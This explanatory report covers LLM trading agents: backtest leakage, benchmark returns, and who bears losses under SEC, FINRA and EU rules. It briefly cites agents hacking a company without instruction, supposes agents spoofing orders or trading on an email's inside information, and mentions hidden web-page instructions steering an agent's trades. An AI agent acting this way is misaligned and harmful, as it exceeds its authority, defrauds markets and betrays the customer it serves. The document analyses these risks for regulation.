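Reporting seems to have improved sharply, but part of the change may come from how Xia and colleagues gathered the studies. They searched several databases in the first round and a single preprint site in the second, and they checked the first round's entries more thoroughly. The share of studies reporting how orders execute barely changed, from 58 to 59 per cent. At most 37 of the 80 studies could have met all four standards, one from the first round and 36 from the second. Studies that report their costs can also set them too low.

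Testing language models on past markets raises a problem that older trading programs did not have, because the model's training data may describe what happened next. For example, a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 may have been trained on accounts of that month's crash. Splitting the data by date doesn't help if the model's training covered both periods. Live contests avoid this problem, but researchers can't rerun the same day to measure how much of a result was due to luck.

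*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tried to deal with both problems by avoiding data from the future and running many tests. In its 91 runs of six models, no model earned a significant *alpha*, the part of a return that remains after accounting for movements in the market and in common types of stock. Those movements explained a median of 78 per cent of the return, and the agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. A developer who reports only the best of several runs can therefore show a respectable profit even if the agent has no skill.

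In a test of newer models, none beat a portfolio that simply held every stock in equal amounts. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models develop strategies for Chinese stocks using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested one final strategy from each on 2024. The test included trading costs and the effect of each order on the price. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine. The models may even have learned about 2024 in training, which should have made the test easier.

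Public results could still understate what agents can do. In the Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor republished, Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, says the same agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and faster execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage, but he expects anyone who builds a successful one to keep quiet about it. Customers can't use any successes kept private as evidence when choosing an agent, and the agents available to the public may not use the same methods.

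## Who is responsible for an agent's trades

Suppose a customer with $10,000 in a brokerage account tells an outside agent to buy $1,000 of XYZ. The agent relies on an old price and buys 100 shares instead of 20, at $50 each. The stock falls to $40 before the customer notices. The customer has lost $200 on the 20 shares they wanted and $800 on the 80 extra shares.

Five parties had a part in that order.

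| Party | Part in the order | What binds it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | connected the agent and gave the instruction | the broker's terms |
| Agent builder | wrote the program that supplied the old price | the software's licence or a contract with the customer |
| Model provider | ran the model that generated the order | its terms of service |
| Broker | accepted the order and sent it to the market | securities rules and its contract with the customer |
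| Exchange | matched the order with a seller | securities rules and its own rulebook |

The customer will probably bear the $800 loss, even though the broker has the strictest legal duties. The broker's terms determine how the two share a loss, while the rules on orders exist mainly to protect the market and the broker's own finances.

### What the customer agrees to

Robinhood tells customers on its help page for outside agents that all investment decisions are theirs, even when an agent places the orders. Customers assume all risk for the agent's trades and for any use of their data by the AI provider. They must review the account, monitor its positions and make sure the agent is working as intended. Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. It also warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so customers may be unable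 to supervise the agent as required.

These terms can't remove Robinhood's duties to its regulators, because US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with the rules. But a broker that breaks a rule doesn't automatically owe the customer compensation. To recover the $800, the customer would usually have to bring an arbitration claim and show that the broker did something wrong, such as failing to apply a limit it had promised. Here the broker executed the order it received, and the old price came from someone else's program.

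The outcome could be different if a thief had logged in and placed the order, since the customer never authorised the thief. A hidden instruction on a web page is a harder case, because a stranger caused the trade but the customer's own agent sent it. Robinhood's disclosures contain no exception for this situation.

### Limits that the broker must control

The main US rule on orders is the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which Knight Capital broke in 2012. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private trading venue), or that give customers access to one. Those customers include individuals, according to *Market Access*, a summary by FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC.

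The broker must have controls that reject an order if it would take the customer over a pre-set credit limit, if its price or size is outside appropriate bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate. Other controls must block trades in securities that the customer may not trade, restrict access to approved people and accounts, and immediately report executed trades to surveillance staff. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

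Paragraph (d) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) that it required this because some brokers had been relying on their customers to run the checks, and such a customer "would be policing itself". A broker may use software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer. Only the broker's staff may adjust the controls, and they must be able to monitor them in real time.

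Output validation on the customer's computer can't fulfill the broker's duty, however good the code is. If the customer's program rejects orders above $1,000, the customer can change that limit to $100,000 without the broker knowing. The broker also doesn't control an outside agent's prompt or its model's training. These safeguards may protect the customer, but the broker must not rely on them.

A customer's approval of an order can't replace the broker's controls either. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explain that the rule covers both orders typed by a person and orders generated by a computer. If any electronic system helps execute the order, the checks before the trade must be automated.

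A broker can also lose control of its limits by outsourcing them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that examiners found firms that did not understand how a vendor's controls worked, and firms that let a trading venue set the financial limits on their orders without being involved. A broker that installs a ready-made policy gate for agents could make the same mistakes.

### Why the wrong order may still comply

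The financial part of Rule 15c3-5 limits the *broker's* exposure. The customer had $10,000 in cash, so a $5,000 purchase put almost none of the broker's money at risk. The price was correct, the size was ordinary, and there was no earlier order to duplicate. A broker could therefore follow the rule and still let the order through.

Brokers may set tighter limits. Under the staff answers, they should use reasonable business judgment to choose the amount, based on the customer's finances and trading patterns, then document the choice and keep it under review. If an account goes from three trades a month to forty a day after the customer connects an agent, the old limit may no longer be appropriate.

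The protection also depends on the order's route. Rule 15c3-5 does not bind a broker that reaches the exchange only through a second broker. The second broker must set a credit limit for the first broker as a whole, but need not set one for each of that broker's customers. If the limit were $20 million, the XYZ order would use 0.025 per cent of it. Retail brokers also send many orders to wholesale trading firms, which can fill them from their own holdings without using an exchange.

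The rule covers securities, including options on shares, but not ordinary futures contracts or a crypto token such as Bitcoin. If an agent trades both shares and crypto for the same customer, the rule can therefore apply to one order and not the next.

### Supervision by the broker

FINRA's broader rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires each member firm to maintain a system for supervising "each associated person", and final responsibility rests with the firm. Associated persons are, roughly, the people who work for the firm or control it. They include the employees who design the agent interface, choose its limits and answer its alerts, but not a customer's agent.

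In comments that the SEC quoted in 2010, FINRA argued that the rules then in force required a broker to "supervise all orders for which it is the broker of record", including those that customers enter through its market access. Rule 3110 later replaced one of those rules. On this view, Robinhood has to supervise the orders that outside agents send, even though it can truthfully state that it does not supervise the agents.

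FINRA's guidance on AI has become more specific over the past year, but its rules have not changed. In its December 2025 oversight report, FINRA reminded firms that its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read the same report as a warning against setting up a system and then forgetting about it, and noted that autonomous agents may raise new questions for supervisors. In January, FINRA named "trade execution agents" as one type of agent in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and asked firms to describe their experience to help it write future guidance.

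FINRA published its latest oversight report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA treats agents as an emerging risk because they can drift beyond their intended task and compound their own errors, and because firms may be unable to audit what they did. It suggests that firms limit agents' access to systems, keep detailed activity logs, establish clear authority to shut an agent down, and block agents from systems for trading, payments or account changes.

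The last suggestion probably concerns agents that brokers use in their own work, such as one that summarises customer complaints and has no reason to place an order. If it applied to the agents that customers connect, it would rule out trading agents. That leaves brokers without a clear list of safeguards for customers' agents.

### The builder, the model provider and the exchange

The agent's builder made the mistake in this example, because its program supplied a price from before the reverse split. If the customer wrote the program, the customer alone is responsible. If the program is free open-source code, it usually comes "as is", with no promise that it works. A customer who paid for the program has a better claim, though the seller's terms may also limit what it owes.

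The model provider is less directly connected to the error, because the model calculated correctly from the price it received. The customer's case against the provider would be stronger if the model had received the right price and failed to use it. But general-purpose models come with warnings about mistakes, and a court would have to decide how much those warnings protect the provider. Seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC in June that AI firms have so far operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

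An exchange deals mostly with the broker, not the broker's customer. When the SEC was writing its rule, the New York Stock Exchange argued that it must be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order and that tracing orders past its own members would be impractical. The SEC agreed that a broker is responsible for all trading under its market identifier, the code attached to its orders. Exchanges can cancel some trades made in obvious error, but they judge error mainly by how far the trade's price was from the market price. The XYZ order filled at the market price, so the seller would keep the money.

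### The European rules on trading algorithms

The EU regulates the algorithm more directly. Its main law on investment firms, MiFID II, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer decides whether, when, at what price or in what quantity to trade, with little or no human involvement. This definition is broad enough to include trading by a language model. A more detailed 2017 regulation, usually called RTS 6, lists what firms that trade this way must do.

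| RTS 6 requirement | What it involves | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | test before first use and after any substantial update, including for unintended behaviour | the same input can produce different orders, and a provider may update the model |
| Pre-trade controls | limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages | none, because the limits work on the order |
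| Kill functionality | cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all venues | none, if the control is outside the model |
| Traceability | identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order | the broker may not know which model an outside agent uses |

The third row goes further than Rule 15c3-5, which does not expressly require a kill switch. It also goes further than the control in Robinhood's employee agreement, where switching off the agent does not cancel submitted orders.

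But RTS 6 applies to investment firms, and a private customer who trades their own savings is normally not one. A broker that only passes on an order isn't trading algorithmically, because MiFID II excludes systems that only route orders. If the broker runs the agent itself, as Robinhood does with its in-app agents in the US, the broker's software helps to choose the stock and the quantity, so the case for applying RTS 6 is much stronger. Whether a firm had to test the algorithm behind the XYZ order could therefore depend on who runs the agent.

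MiFID II has separate rules for brokers that give clients direct electronic access to a trading venue. As Markets Media described them before they took effect, the broker must stop clients from exceeding pre-set trading and credit limits, monitor their trading, and prevent trades that could disrupt the market. An ordinary online brokerage account usually doesn't count as direct access, even with an agent connected to it, because the customer can't control exactly when an order reaches the venue.

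### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions. One is about herding, and most of the others are about responsibility, including whether a broker's duties change when the customer chooses an outside agent, what liability AI developers face, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

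They also asked whether the SEC had approved agentic trading before its launch, and whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as approval of trades, transaction logs, a process for customer disputes, restrictions on the data a model can see, and limits on funding, positions and order size. They further asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on invented information, hidden instructions or social-media rumours.

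The letter asked for written answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. That may mean little, because the signatories are in the minority party and can't compel an answer, and agencies sometimes reply to such letters privately.

Atkins had already described his general approach in a May speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He also promised not to dictate which models firms use.

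As elmerdata.ai points out, that principle is easy to apply when a broker builds the agent, but not when the broker supplies the account, another company supplies the model, and the customer connects them. Robinhood can argue that the customer deployed the agent. The customer can reply that Robinhood built the connection, published the list of tools and advertised the service. The most natural division makes Robinhood responsible for the tools on its server, including their limits, and the customer responsible for the choice of agent. The SEC has not adopted this division or any other.

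Enforcement has not settled the question either. None of the five developments in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) involves a trading agent. The firm also notes that Hester Peirce's resignation in October left the SEC with two commissioners.

### Whether the broker is giving advice

The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when recommending a stock. For example, a broker who recommended putting $5,000 into one stock to someone with $10,000 would need a reasonable basis for thinking the purchase suited that person. This duty does not apply when the customer chooses the stock alone. Robinhood classes its agentic accounts as self-directed and notes that its sample instructions, one of which asks for a portfolio of little-known companies, are not recommendations.

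This position is reasonable for an outside agent. Robinhood's server receives an order for 100 shares but doesn't choose them. Likewise, a broker hasn't given advice when a customer reads a newspaper column and phones in an order.

The argument is weaker for agents inside the app, where the broker picks the available models, runs the program and shows the result on its own screen. Suppose a customer asks such an agent for a safe place to put $5,000 and it proposes XYZ. US regulators decide whether a message is a recommendation partly by whether it would reasonably prompt the investor to trade, and they are more likely to treat it as one when it is tailored to that investor. A proposal that names a stock and an amount, based on the customer's holdings, fits that description well. A disclaimer would help the broker but might not be enough.

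The model provider could also count as an adviser. US law defines an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay, with an exception for publishers whose advice is impersonal. A general chatbot that explains what a bond is looks like a publisher, but an agent sold for trading that reads a customer's account before choosing a stock looks much less like one. Registering as an adviser would bring a duty of loyalty and care to the customer, a much greater obligation than offering software "as is".

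### Whether the existing rules are enough

Financial firms mostly want the present approach to continue. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators, held roundtables on AI in the spring. Participants at the May meeting asked for rules that focus on outcomes and are no stricter for AI than for people, but some participants at the March meeting wanted regulators to update their expectations for human oversight of agents (FSOC, 2026).

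Rule 15c3-5 is a good argument for their side. The SEC wrote it in 2010, long before language models could trade. It covers an agent's order unchanged because its tests apply to the order, not to whoever chose it. A rule written in 2023 about the models of that year would already be out of date. The SEC proposed a rule that year on brokers' use of predictive technology but withdrew it in 2025. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to revisit the issues raised by that proposal.

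But treating people and agents identically may lead to different outcomes. A person who misreads a price buys 100 shares once, while an agent with the same error may buy again at its next run. A popular agent program can also repeat the error in thousands of accounts on the same morning. If regulators care about outcomes, they may need to set tighter limits for agents, which the firms asked them not to do.

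The existing rules also omit much of what would protect the customer. Neither Rule 15c3-5 nor Rule 3110 expressly requires a cap on what an agent can lose for its owner, a check on the sources it reads, or an approval step that the agent can't complete itself. The safeguards that Foster and Sherman list would fill part of this gap. Before deciding whether a new rule is needed, the SEC or FINRA could issue guidance for brokers, such as recommending a default daily loss limit on agentic accounts that customers can raise. The limit would be a small inconvenience to customers who want more freedom, and it would stop a malfunctioning agent in an account that nobody is watching.

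### Manipulation when nobody chose the trade

The XYZ order was a mistake, but an agent can also place orders that would be a crime if a person had planned them. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, starts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction. Hall asks what could stand in for *scienter* if something similar happened in the securities markets. Scienter is the legal term for a guilty state of mind, which US law requires for most securities fraud.

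US law generally treats an AI agent as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. When a human employee trades illegally, the law can often attribute that person's knowledge and intent to the employer. When a program makes the trade, the law has no state of mind to attribute, so responsibility depends on what the people involved with the program knew.

Suppose an agent places large orders to sell XYZ, cancels them once the price has dropped, and then buys. If the customer told it to do this, the case is simple, because the customer intended the deception and used a program to carry it out. If the customer only told it to make money, but left it running after three warnings from the broker, a regulator could argue recklessness. US courts often accept recklessness in place of intent in civil fraud cases if the person ignored an obvious danger. If the customer never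 looked at the account, it may be impossible to show that anyone had the necessary state of mind.

Insider trading raises the same problem. In the earlier example, the agent read a friend's email about a takeover and bought XYZ. Under SEC rules, a trade is generally illegal if the trader was aware of the inside information when making it. A customer who had read the email and left the agent free to act on it would probably be liable. A customer who had never opened it could argue that they didn't know about the takeover, and the agent's log might be the only evidence that the email influenced the trade.

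One solution, which the EU has partly adopted, is to drop the requirement of intent. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can penalise orders that give, or are likely to give, a false signal about supply or price, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. This prevents people from escaping liability by leaving the decision to a program. But honest traders also cancel many orders, and a detector can mistake a legitimate market maker for a manipulator, as tests by Nandi and colleagues showed. Without a test of intent, a regulator needs another way to distinguish them, such as checking whether the trader had a genuine commercial reason.

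Another approach is to penalise poor supervision instead of the manipulation itself. Rule 15c3-5 already requires brokers to send trade reports to surveillance staff immediately, and a regulator can show that a broker ignored them without proving what anyone intended. The SEC's case against Knight concerned missing controls rather than motive. A similar duty would require people who run agents to set limits, keep a log and act on warnings. It would suit professional firms better than a customer with $1,200 in an account, who has no surveillance staff and may not recognise spoofing in a list of cancelled orders.

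For those customers, the broker is in the best position to notice. Some brokers made a similar point to the SEC in 2010, when they argued that the firm with the direct customer relationship can best identify violations that depend on intent. But when a customer uses an outside agent, that firm sees the orders without the prompt, which may be the only record of what the customer wanted.
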